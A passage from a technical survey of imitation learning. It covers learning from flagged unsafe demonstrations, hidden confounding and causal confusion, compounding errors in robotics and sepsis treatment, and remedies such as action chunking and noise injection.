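Pointing out bad behaviour may be easier than certifying good behaviour. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts with 50 demonstrations marked as undesirable and 200 unmarked ones, some good and some bad. It learns a risk score for each state-action pair, then clones the unmarked demonstrations, giving less weight to those with a high total score.

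An unmarked demonstration may be as bad as a marked one, so SafeMIL compares groups of demonstrations. If a share $\alpha$ of the unmarked demonstrations are good, a random group of $K$ contains at least one good demonstration with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. If a fifth are good, for example, a group of 16 contains a good one about 97 per cent of the time. The marked group should then have the higher average risk, provided that all bad demonstrations are about equally risky. The test data made this task easier, because SafeMIL drew bad demonstrations from the riskiest quarter of the available runs and good ones from the safest quarter, leaving out the borderline cases.

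*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), a later method from the same group, allows for intermediate levels of risk. It adds a penalty to the cloning loss for actions that the learned score predicts will lead to risk later. In six simulated tasks, plain cloning performed well but copied the risky behaviour, while OSIL usually kept the performance and reduced the risk. In the task where the researchers reduced the number of marked demonstrations from 50 to 5, OSIL's results worsened as the number fell.

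Both methods learn the risk score by comparing totals. If $C_N$ is the total score of the marked behaviour and $C_U$ that of the unmarked behaviour, the model's probability that the marked behaviour is riskier is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_N-C_U)}}$$

Only the difference between the two totals matters, so a bad habit that is equally common in both sets cancels out. The methods therefore miss faults that everyone shares and faults that nobody has thought to mark.

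Marking is also harder in medicine than in driving, where running a red light is plainly wrong. If a hospital marked the records of patients who died, the risk score could end up penalising vasopressors, because the sickest patients tend to receive the most of these drugs and are also the most likely to die. A reviewer would have to judge the treatment decisions instead.

Seo and colleagues combine two kinds of expert, one cautious and one effective. Their method, DexDICE, imitates the effective expert but tries to use only actions that the cautious expert has taken in similar situations:

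$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{supp}(d_\pi)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(d_S)$$

Here $d_\pi$, $d_P$ and $d_S$ are the state-action occupancies of the policy, the effective expert and the cautious expert. The support, written supp, is the set of state-action pairs that occur at all. The policy may therefore choose a fast action often even if the cautious expert chose it rarely. Methods that instead keep the policy's frequencies close to the cautious expert's tend to make the policy slow as well as safe.

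DexDICE stayed within the safety limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks, while a policy cloned from the effective expert did so on 5. On the wheeled robot, DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle, and was about as fast as the policy cloned from the aggressive runs. Ten trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of about one in four.

The researchers prove that an ideal solution to the problem would, with high probability, never enter the unsafe region. They explain that the proof does not cover the policy they train, because that policy gives every possible action some probability, including actions outside the safe set. Correcting each action before the robot carries it out reduces this mismatch but does not eliminate it.

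The proof also assumes that everything the cautious expert does is safe. If that expert overlooks a hazard, DexDICE will treat the dangerous action as permitted. The method needs enough overlap between the two experts, and it performed poorly with only two cautious demonstrations. In a hospital, it would be hard even to decide who the cautious expert is, because a doctor who gives low doses may be withholding treatment that patients need.

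Developers can add a fairness penalty to the loss to reduce differences between groups. In *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes*, Liu, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) minimise the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of how strongly the predictions depend on a protected attribute, such as sex. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this dependence but usually lowers accuracy. Their main fairness criterion, equalised odds, allows predictions to differ between groups only as far as the true outcomes differ.

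In one experiment, a network was trained to copy doctors' decisions about sepsis treatment in MIMIC-III. Without the penalty, the network's predictions for men and women with the same true outcome differed by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the penalty, the difference fell to 0.00, while accuracy fell only from 0.82 to 0.81. The original difference was small and varied considerably between runs, so this is a mild test of the penalty.

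The penalty can work only if developers know each patient's group, so they have to keep data such as race or sex instead of deleting it. Equalised odds also requires a trustworthy label for the true outcome. Liu and colleagues computed theirs from organ-failure scores and lactate levels at the next time step, when the treatment could already have affected them. A fairness penalty removes only differences between groups, so if doctors undertreat men and women equally, the policy can satisfy the criterion and still undertreat everyone. The penalty also does nothing for groups that the developers did not list, which is one reason to test a policy on many subgroups before using it.

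The most direct remedy is to learn from outcomes, as offline reinforcement learning does. Weisenthal describes a way to estimate how well a new policy would have done from old records:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi(T\mid Z)}{\pi_D(T\mid Z)}\,U\right]$$

$T$ is the treatment, $Z$ the patient's characteristics and $U$ the value of the result to the patient. The fraction gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would choose more often than the doctors did. Suppose the doctors gave the higher dose to 30 per cent of older patients, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each older patient who received the higher dose counts about 3.3 times, and the others count zero times. If the higher dose led to better results, the estimate shows it, even though most of the doctors were wrong.

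This can correct a shared habit that imitation would copy, but it requires more information than the other remedies. The record must contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the result, and no one can confirm that it does from the data alone. Someone must also decide what counts as a good result, and patients differ, for example, in how willing they are to tolerate the side effects of statins.

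A poor choice of outcome brings the bias back. Adam and colleagues describe health systems that selected patients for extra care with algorithms that used each patient's healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. These systems were far less likely to refer Black patients than similar White patients. Cost partly reflects how much care people receive, so a group that receives too little care can look healthier than it is.

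Outcomes also cannot reveal a mistake that every doctor makes. If no older patient in the record received the higher dose, the denominator for that dose is zero and there are no results to weight. Learning from outcomes depends on decisions that departed from the habit, which a majority vote would discard.

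## What happens when the expert knew something the record leaves out?

Imitating a good expert can produce a bad policy if the expert's decisions depended on something missing from the record. A doctor may suspect bleeding because a patient looks pale, or hold back fluids because a daughter mentions her father's heart trouble. A person controlling a robot arm may steer it around a cup outside the camera's view. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) note that clinicians rely on what they see and on conversations with patients, which medical records typically do not code. Emergency patients also often have no earlier record at the hospital, so the data may omit other illnesses that complicate sepsis.

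A missing factor is a hidden confounder if it influences both the expert's action and what happens afterwards. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*. A fair coin shows 0 or 1, and an action, also 0 or 1, earns one point if it differs from the coin. The expert sees the coin, always picks the other number and always scores 1. The record contains only the actions, half of them 0 and half of them 1. An imitator that learns these frequencies perfectly has an average score of

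$$\tfrac12\,\pi(0)+\tfrac12\,\pi(1)=\tfrac12$$

The answer is one half for any policy that cannot see the coin, so more demonstrations would not help. Similarly, suppose that half of the septic patients who look alike in the record have a weak heart and need little fluid, while the others need a lot. A doctor who listens to each patient's chest may treat them all correctly, but a policy that copies the doctor from the record gives half of them the wrong amount. A majority vote can remove random slips, but it does not help here because the variation in the record came from good judgement.

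The record also cannot show how much worse the copy would do than the expert. Suppose doctors gave a higher dose to 30 per cent of similar-looking patients and a lower dose to the rest, and 90 per cent recovered on each dose. The record doesn't show how the patients on the lower dose would have done on the higher one. Giving everyone the higher dose could therefore produce a recovery rate anywhere from 27 per cent, if none of those patients would have recovered on it, to 97 per cent, if all of them would have. If a copy gave the higher dose to a random 30 per cent of patients, as few as 52 per cent of all patients could recover.

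Ruan and colleagues extend this reasoning to sequences of decisions. They prove that if hidden factors may affect both the rewards and the next state, there is always some environment consistent with the record in which every policy does worse than the expert. A policy might still match the expert in the real environment, but the data cannot confirm it. The researchers offer methods with guarantees for cases where hidden factors affect only the rewards or only the next state.

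*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* points out that a patient's history can partly reveal a factor that the expert saw. For example, if earlier fluids left a patient short of breath, the heart is probably weak. History is less useful when the expert could not see the factor either, as with a vibration that shakes both a vehicle and the hand steering it. Such disturbances create false links between states and actions.

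### By-products mistaken for causes

Extra information in the record can also mislead a policy. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian ahead. When that policy drives, the light comes on only if the policy brakes, so it has no signal to start braking. This mistake of treating a by-product of the expert's action as its cause is called causal confusion. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered drives well.

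In a hospital, an existing order could act like the brake light. Suppose doctors leave the vasopressor dose unchanged at 90 per cent of time steps. A policy that always repeats the previous dose would match 90 per cent of their recorded doses, but it would never start the drug.

De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs in several simulated tasks. All the policies had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or failed completely. In the video game Pong, the extra input reduced the error on recordings but lowered the score in play.

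They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy. The results varied widely between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Coincidences in the training scenes can have the same effect. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee with a cup that is always beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and succeed until someone moves the bowl. More demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place would not correct this mistake, because more data helps only if it includes the relevant variation. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) makes this point about current robot policies that follow written instructions.

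Developers can remove a misleading input if they know which one it is. If they don't, they can use a method from de Haan and colleagues, which trains one network to imitate the expert using any subset of the inputs and then searches for the right subset. To guide the search, developers either ask the expert about states where the subsets lead to different actions, or run the policies and compare their rewards. The search needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger, but it still required access to the expert or the environment, because developers generally can't tell from recorded data alone which inputs cause the expert's actions and which are by-products.

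Other remedies use other outside information. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) identifies misleading inputs by varying the state in which demonstrations start, which is feasible for a robot but not for a patient. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look while they act, which might show that a driver was watching the pedestrian and not the dashboard.

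### When copying is still possible

Developers need a way to choose inputs, because hidden confounding calls for more of them and causal confusion for fewer. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) offers a method that starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows show which variables influence which others. Its main example is a policy trained on drone footage of a motorway. The drivers react to the tail lights of the car in front, but the footage does not show those lights.

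Copying works if the learner receives everything that influenced the expert's choice. It can also work when something is missing, provided the recorded variables block every side route between the action and the outcome, meaning any connection other than the effect of the action itself. The tail light creates a side route because it affects both the driver's acceleration and whether that acceleration is safe. If the light influenced the driver but did not affect the outcome, a policy based on the cars' speeds and positions could match the driver's average performance. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for someone who knows only the diagram and not the numbers in the data, imitation is possible exactly when some set of recorded variables blocks every side route.

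An additional input can open a side route between the expert's action and the outcome. In a partly synthetic version of the motorway task, the researchers also recorded whether a car on the left was braking. That car brakes because of the tail light or because of bad weather, and the weather also affects the outcome. Among the cases where it braked, those without a tail light are more likely to involve bad weather. The extra input therefore links the driver's reaction to the weather, although the driver was reacting only to the light. The distribution of outcomes was 0.29 away from the expert's for a policy that used this input and 0.002 away for one that ignored it.

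If no blocking set exists, imitation is sometimes still possible, depending on the actual frequencies in the data. Suppose a drug affects survival only through blood pressure, which the record contains. A policy could then be trained to reproduce the distribution of blood pressures that the doctors achieved. This works only if the drug's effect on blood pressure can be determined from the data and no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and survival. In intensive care, the severity of the illness would usually violate the second condition.

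In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested how the choice of inputs affects imitation on longer tasks. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in a hidden wind. The expert knew which way the robot was facing, but the imitators had only a compass that the wind disturbed. When the wind changed after training, four ordinary imitation methods never reached the goal. Behaviour cloning without the compass succeeded 78 per cent of the time in the smaller maze, close to the expert's 88 per cent.

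While the wind stayed the same, three of the ordinary methods had scored about as well as their counterparts without the compass, so a test under the original conditions would have missed the problem. The researchers' own methods did better in larger mazes, but they learn partly by acting in the maze, and a hospital could not let a method learn that way. All these methods also need a correct causal diagram, which people have to draw from their knowledge of the task.

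### Noisy measurements in a new hospital

Sometimes the record contains only an inaccurate measurement of the missing factor. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) consider an expert who acts on the recorded state $s$ and a hidden condition $U$ from the previous time step. The learner sees only $W$, a noisy measurement of $U$. A clone that uses $W$ can fail in a hospital whose devices have different errors, while one that ignores $W$ can fail where the relationship between $s$ and $U$ is different.

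Their method, CausIL, aims for a different policy:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(s)=\arg\max_a\;\Pr\big(\pi_E(s,U)=a\big)$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's rule, and $U$ follows its distribution across all patients, not just those in state $s$. The policy picks the action that the expert would choose most often if every patient were in state $s$.

This target gives up useful information for stability. Suppose a severe hidden condition affects 30 per cent of all patients but 60 per cent of those with low blood pressure, and doctors increase treatment for low blood pressure only when the patient has the condition. An ordinary clone increases treatment for every patient with low blood pressure, which matches the doctors' decisions in 60 per cent of those cases. CausIL's target does not increase it for any of them and matches in only 40 per cent. In a second hospital, where 20 per cent of patients with low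 blood pressure have the condition, the same clone matches in 20 per cent of cases and the target in 80 per cent. The target stays the same only if the condition is about as common overall in both hospitals and the doctors follow the same rule.

To find this policy without observing $U$, CausIL uses two indirect signs of it: the noisy measurement $W$ and the previous recorded state $z$. For each action $a$, it looks for a function $h_a$ that satisfies

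$$\Pr(a\mid z,s)=\sum_w h_a(w,s)\Pr(w\mid z,s)\quad\text{for every } z$$

The first step works backwards from the noisy measurement to the effect of the hidden condition. Averaging $h_a(w,s)$ over all patients' measurements then gives the probability that the expert would choose $a$ if everyone were in state $s$.

The calculation is valid only under several assumptions. Both signs must provide enough information to distinguish the levels of the hidden condition. Every recorded state must be possible at every level of that condition. The measurement error must not depend on the recorded states, and no second hidden factor can link the state to the expert's action. The last assumption could fail if a doctor also responds to a patient's pallor, and the data might not show it.

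Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on hourly intensive-care records from several hospitals. They used five vital signs as the state and treated lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, as the hidden condition. The records did not include treatments, so they simulated a doctor who chose among three levels of support. CausIL made fewer errors than the clones when the test patients had longer stays and higher lactate. It also made fewer errors when the measurement error changed, a change that made the clone using the noisy measurement much worse. But the simulated doctor followed the kind of rule that CausIL assumes, and the test measured agreement with that doctor, not patients' health.

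### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

Sensitivity analysis takes a different approach, which is to assume a limit on the hidden factor's influence and calculate the worst result within that limit. Kallus and Zhou (2018) use it in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* to learn treatment policies from records that include outcomes. Let $\tilde e$ be the share of similar-looking patients who received a treatment, and $e$ the true probability for one of them, given what the doctor knew. The limit $\Gamma$ applies to the ratio of the odds:

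$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{e/(1-e)}{\tilde e/(1-\tilde e)}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

$\Gamma=1$ means there is no hidden confounding. If $\Gamma=2$ and 30 per cent of similar patients received the higher dose, the true probability that any one of them would receive it is between about 18 and 46 per cent. In the weighting method that Weisenthal describes, the weight for each patient who received the higher dose, which would be about 3.3 without hidden confounding, could then be anywhere from about 2.2 to 5.7.

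The worst case gives the smallest weights to patients who recovered and the largest to those who died. If 90 per cent of patients on the higher dose recovered, the worst-case estimate of the recovery rate from giving it to everyone is 77 per cent at $\Gamma=2$ and 51 per cent at $\Gamma=5$. Kallus and Zhou choose the policy with the best worst-case result relative to standard care, and keep standard care if no other policy reliably beats it. With enough data, their policy does no worse than standard care on average, as long as the true confounding stays within the chosen limit.

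No amount of data can reveal the right value of $\Gamma$. For example, doctors might have given a higher dose to 30 per cent of patients, and about 90 per cent of those patients recovered. If the doctors chose them for reasons unrelated to how they would respond, about 90 per cent of all patients would recover on the higher dose. If the doctors recognised the only patients who could benefit, about 27 per cent would. The data would be the same in both cases, because the record doesn't include how the other patients would have responded to the higher dose.

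Analysts therefore have to judge how much an unrecorded factor could plausibly affect treatment. They can hide a recorded variable such as age, measure how much the treatment odds change, and ask whether an unrecorded factor could change them as much. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the doctors who made the decisions.

Studies of hormone therapy after menopause show how large the error can be. Kallus and Zhou report that an observational study linked the therapy to 40 to 50 per cent less heart disease. In the parallel randomised trial, heart disease rose so much among treated women that the investigators stopped that part early. One proposed explanation is that women who chose the therapy also exercised more and ate better. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on the observational data and evaluated them on the trial data, using blood pressure plus an artificial benefit for treatment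 as the outcome. Policies that ignored hidden confounding did harm, while their own policies, which allowed for it, improved on giving no treatment across a range of settings.

Repeated decisions make the problem much worse. Namkoong and colleagues describe a treatment that has no effect but is given slightly more often to patients who will do well anyway. With $\Gamma=2$, doctors might treat those patients at 59 per cent of steps and the others at 41 per cent. Among patients treated at every step, good outcomes outnumber bad ones by a factor of $\Gamma^{T/2}$, where $T$ is the number of decisions. The factor is about 1.4 after one decision. After 20 decisions, which is 80 hours of sepsis care in four-hour steps, it is 1,024, so almost every patient treated throughout does well even though the treatment does nothing.

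Namkoong and colleagues obtain useful bounds by assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival. In a sepsis simulator, their method still showed that early antibiotics were better with $\Gamma$ as high as 5.6, whereas a simpler bound failed above 1.75. The assumption is plausible if staff follow a protocol based on recorded measurements after that decision. It is much less plausible for vasopressor doses that doctors adjust after examining the patient.

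## Why can small copying errors grow once the policy acts?

A policy's mistake changes the next state, and the policy then has to act in that state. Mislabeling a photograph, by contrast, doesn't change which photograph a program receives next.

Suppose the robot arm that hands over screwdrivers learned from demonstrations in which the operator brought the tool in along nearly the same path every time. If the learned policy turns the arm slightly too little at one step, the robot's hand ends up a centimetre to the left of that path. The unfamiliar camera image makes the next action less accurate, and the policy may turn the arm too little again. After ten steps, which take a second, the hand may be five centimetres off and approaching the person from an angle the operator never used. The policy may then hold the screwdriver out of reach or push it towards the person's arm, although no single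 action was far from what the operator would have done.

### The classical bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $H$ be the horizon, which is the number of steps in the task. Let $e$ be the average probability, over the states the expert visits, that the policy chooses a different action from the expert. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost $J$ satisfies

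$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi_D)+eH^2$$

Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert, so the probability that it ever makes a mistake is at most $eH$. In the worst case, the policy never recovers and every remaining step has a cost of 1, so a mistake can add up to $H$ to the total cost. Multiplying these two bounds gives $eH^2$.

A handover that lasts ten seconds has 100 steps. If $e=0.01$, the bound is 100, which is the whole horizon, so it does not rule out failure at every step. If the policy recovered immediately from each mistake, the total would be only about $eH=1$. A policy that has a 1 per cent chance of a first mistake at each step and never recovers would spend, on average, about 37 of the 100 steps off course.

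Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that quadratic growth does occur in some tasks. Guaranteeing linear growth requires a low error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, so they have the expert correct the policy during training.

### When the horizon stops mattering

Plain behaviour cloning can sometimes avoid this growth. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss over whole runs instead of single steps. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once during a run. The policy and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree, so $p$ is the same whichever is in control. A run without a disagreement earns the same reward as the expert, and a run with one earns at most $R$ less, where $R$ is the range of the total reward. The policy's expected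 reward is therefore at most $Rp$ below the expert's.

Training keeps $p$ small, because a policy that often disagreed somewhere in a run would fit the recorded runs badly. With $n$ demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected reward lost}\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear in this bound, but the loss can still depend on it through $R$ or $|\Pi|$. To prevent this, the total reward must stay within a fixed range however long the task is, as it does when a handover either succeeds or fails, and the policy must use the same parameters at every step, as most neural-network policies do. If every step earns its own reward, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows linearly with the horizon. If the policy also has separate parameters for each step, the growth is quadratic again.

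The proof also assumes that one candidate policy matches the expert exactly and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. If the expert's choices vary, halving the loss can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can then grow with $H^2$.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari video game, using tasks of different lengths. When they scaled the total reward to a fixed range, the gap between the policy and the expert did not grow as the tasks got longer.

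### Why continuous actions are harder

Both bounds rely on the policy choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. That is possible when there are 25 dose combinations. But a robot arm that aims within a tenth of a millimetre of the expert's target still chooses a different action at every step, so $e=1$. The classical bound for 100 steps is then 10,000, which is too large to be useful.

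Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the errors instead. Their main result concerns stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance fades. If two runs have states $x$ and $x'$ and actions $u$ and $u'$, stability means that

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\;\le\;C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

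for some $C\ge 1$ and some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. With $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, a displacement of one centimetre shrinks to about 1.2 millimetres after 20 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which a simple imitator's error grows exponentially, even though the system is stable both when left alone and under the expert's control. A simple imitator is a smooth policy that depends only on the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Over $H$ steps, its error in use is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the error that a good learner could achieve on the expert's states, up to a cap. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result holds for any way of training such a policy from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning.

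The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each system's state has two coordinates, and the expert always keeps the first, which I'll call the drift, at zero.

In the first system, the right response to drift is to push back by 1.25 times its size. In the second, it is to push in the direction of the drift by about 0.94 times its size, because that system reverses the drift at every step. The demonstrations contain no drift, so they cannot show which system is the real one.

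Suppose the imitator responds to a drift of size $z$ with a push of $az$. One step later, the drift is

$$(1.25+a)\,z\ \text{ in the first system}\qquad\text{or}\qquad(a-0.94)\,z\ \text{ in the second}$$

The drift shrinks in the first system only if $a$ is between $-2.25$ and $-0.25$, and in the second only if $a$ is between about $-0.06$ and $1.94$, so no value of $a$ shrinks it in both. The best compromise, about $-0.16$, multiplies the drift by roughly 1.09 at each step in both systems. At that rate, an error of a hundredth of a millimetre grows to about 8 centimetres after 100 steps. In the full proof, the initial error comes from an opening action that is hard to learn exactly.

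Taking no action would be safe in both systems. In the first system, the second coordinate damps the drift, but the expert's recorded actions cancel that damping, so an imitator that copies them cancels it too. An engineer who knew which system they were controlling could choose a safe response, so the result depends on the dynamics being unknown.

Some systems, such as a balancing robot, are unstable without constant correction. For these systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that there are tasks on which every method that learns only from expert demonstrations fails, whatever form its policy takes. The error can double at each step until it reaches a cap, so 20 steps can multiply it by about a million. The proof requires a fairly complex state, described by about 43 numbers for a 100-step task.

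More varied data can remove the problem. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction around the usual path, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows at most linearly with the horizon. This holds even in a system that is unstable when left alone, as long as the expert stabilises it and the policies are smooth. In the two-system example, such data would include some drift and the expert's response to it, which would reveal the real system. But skilled operators rarely leave the usual path, so their data tends to lack this spread.

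Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a version of the first system. They trained policies on 8,192 demonstrations, ran them for up to 32 steps and measured the largest drift. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its drift when it acted rose. Random actions caused less drift than the learned policies because the system is stable when left alone, though they would not do the expert's task. The researchers designed this system to be difficult. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, but its error did not grow with the horizon. Exponential growth is therefore a risk to guard against, but it should not be expected in every robot.

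### Acting in blocks

A policy that is not simple can escape the two-system trap. For example, it could alternate between the two experts' responses to drift. If the first response is wrong, the drift roughly doubles, and the second response then cancels it.

Action chunking is a more practical remedy. The policy predicts a block of several actions and carries them out without observing the state in between. In the simulation, blocks of four or eight actions reduced the drift. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain that a stable system shrinks deviations during each block, while the policy has fewer chances to amplify them. Suppose a policy's reaction can triple a deviation, and the system then shrinks it by 20 per cent at each step. Blocks of five actions are long enough to stop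 the deviation from growing, because five steps reduce it to slightly less than its original size.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough blocks, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, regardless of the horizon. The proof requires that the system be stable on its own and that the policy would be stable in the model of the system it implicitly relies on. Robot arms often meet the first condition because a fast low-level controller steers the hand to each target position. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the strength of that controller's corrections affects the growth of copying errors.

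In a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out slightly longer blocks of actions raised the success rate considerably. Predicting long blocks but carrying out only the first action did not bring the same benefit. On a simulated running robot that is unstable when left alone, carrying out actions in blocks worked very badly.

Researchers have since disputed how much of chunking's success comes from this mechanism. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy that simply acts on an older state reduces compounding error by the same amount. Its analysis covers smooth, deterministic systems in general, where the error of a policy with blocks of $k$ actions can still grow as $(k+1)^{H/k}$ over $H$ steps. For 32 steps and blocks of eight, the error can grow by a factor of about 6,600, compared with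 more than 4 billion without blocks.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that measures against compounding error changed the best block length only modestly. The best length depended more on whether the expert acted on earlier states as well as the present one. Compounding error had a large effect only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations.

Chunking also delays the arm's reactions, which is a drawback when people are nearby. At ten steps a second, the arm cannot react for most of a second while it carries out a block of eight steps, and a person may move in that time.

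### Recording the way back

When a system is unstable on its own, developers need different data. Zhang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, while recording the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the machine slightly off course, and the recording shows how the expert responds. Because the noise pushes the machine furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, the data contain the most information about those directions.

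Half of the demonstrations in their main theorem are free of noise. Without any clean runs, the policy would learn about the area around the expert's path but too little about the path itself, and some error would remain however many demonstrations it had. With the mixture, the error in use grows at most linearly with the horizon:

$$\text{error in use}\;\lesssim\;\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\times\text{error on the mixed demonstrations}$$

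Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $\lesssim$ omits constants that depend on the system. More noise therefore helps, up to a limit set by how smooth the system and the policies are. The expert must also be able to stabilise the system despite the noise.

On the simulated running robot, this method performed about as well as DAgger, even though the researchers collected all the data before training. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the policy when the noise was large. The experts in these tests were trained programs. Zhang and colleagues also caution that uniform noise may not suit highly dexterous robots.

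Recordings that a robot should not copy, such as failed attempts or aimless play with objects, can still show how to get from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) introduces RISE, a method that uses such recordings. RISE gives a reward of 1 to each step in the expert data and 0 to each step in the other data, then applies offline reinforcement learning. If each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, a state on the expert's path is worth 10 points, a state three steps away about 7.3, and a state ten steps away about 3.5. This rewards the policy for taking the quickest known way back to the expert's path.

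Two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state, so RISE also encourages the policy to consider similar actions in similar states. This lets the policy join part of one recording to part of another.

The table gives success rates for four of the tasks. The extra data came from play in the first three and from failed or poor attempts in the last.

| Task | Cloning expert data only | Cloning all data | RISE |
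|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling pieces (simulated) | 14.7% | 2.0% | 70.7% |
| Threading (simulated) | 17.3% | 0% | 22.7% |
| Placing a lampshade (real robot) | 17.5% | 45.0% | 82.5% |
| Attaching a table leg (real robot) | 25.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

Cloning all the recordings often did worse than cloning only the expert's, because the policy also copied aimless or failed actions. RISE gained little on threading, which requires precision. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that developers must know where a task needs precision and where approximate actions are enough. The method also fails if none of the extra recordings come close to the expert's.

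### When the learner cannot match the expert

More demonstrations do not help if the policy cannot do what the expert does. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can bring a peg close to a hole but cannot insert it as a person would, because it has no sense of touch. Such a policy must make some mistakes, and the best one makes the least harmful ones. The researchers argue that the policy must act in the environment to learn which mistakes those are.

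One method lets the policy practise from chosen starting states. Research on this method shows that these should include states that a good but limited policy can reach, as well as states from the expert's demonstrations. Imperfect recordings can supply such states, but the method is not purely offline because the policy still has to practise.

### What carries over to treatment decisions

Sepsis dosing looks easier than steering a robot arm because there are only 25 actions and at most 20 steps in 80 hours, but the short horizon helps only if the policy is accurate. With $e=0.01$, the classical bound is 4 steps out of 20, and a policy that never recovered from its first mistake would average about 2 steps off course. With $e=0.1$, the bound is 40 steps, more than the whole treatment, and a policy that never recovered would average about 12 steps off course.

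Foster and colleagues' result fits this problem well in one respect, because survival is a single outcome and the total reward therefore does not grow with the number of decisions. Other conditions are doubtful. Doctors differ in how they treat similar patients, which slows learning. They also use information that the record leaves out, so there may be no candidate policy that matches them. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' remedy is to practise, which cannot be done with patients.

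The number of actions is also small partly because researchers sort continuous doses into levels. A policy that chooses the top fluid level counts as agreeing with the doctor whether the doctor gave two litres or four. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the error from such rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition. A septic patient whose blood pressure keeps falling without treatment may not meet the stability condition.

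The remedies from robotics apply only partly to healthcare. A dose order that stands for four hours resembles a block of actions and carries the same risk if the patient deteriorates in the meantime. Adding noise during data collection would mean randomly changing the doses doctors order, which would be an experiment on patients.

Faster control would make medical treatment more like robotics. A pump that adjusted a vasopressor every minute would make 4,800 decisions in 80 hours, each from a nearly continuous range of doses.

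## How is an imitation policy made robust to changed conditions?

Behaviour cloning makes a policy's average error small under the conditions in which the expert worked. A robust method tries to make the error small under the worst of a set of conditions, most of which nobody has recorded. Developers can train a policy for many conditions directly if they can collect demonstrations under those conditions or simulate them accurately. Robustness is harder to get from a fixed dataset recorded under one set of dynamics, such as data from a single hospital's patients or from a robot arm with new motors.

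### Measuring a change in the dynamics

A robust method needs a measure of how far the dynamics have moved from those in the record, which researchers call the nominal dynamics. The usual choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability:

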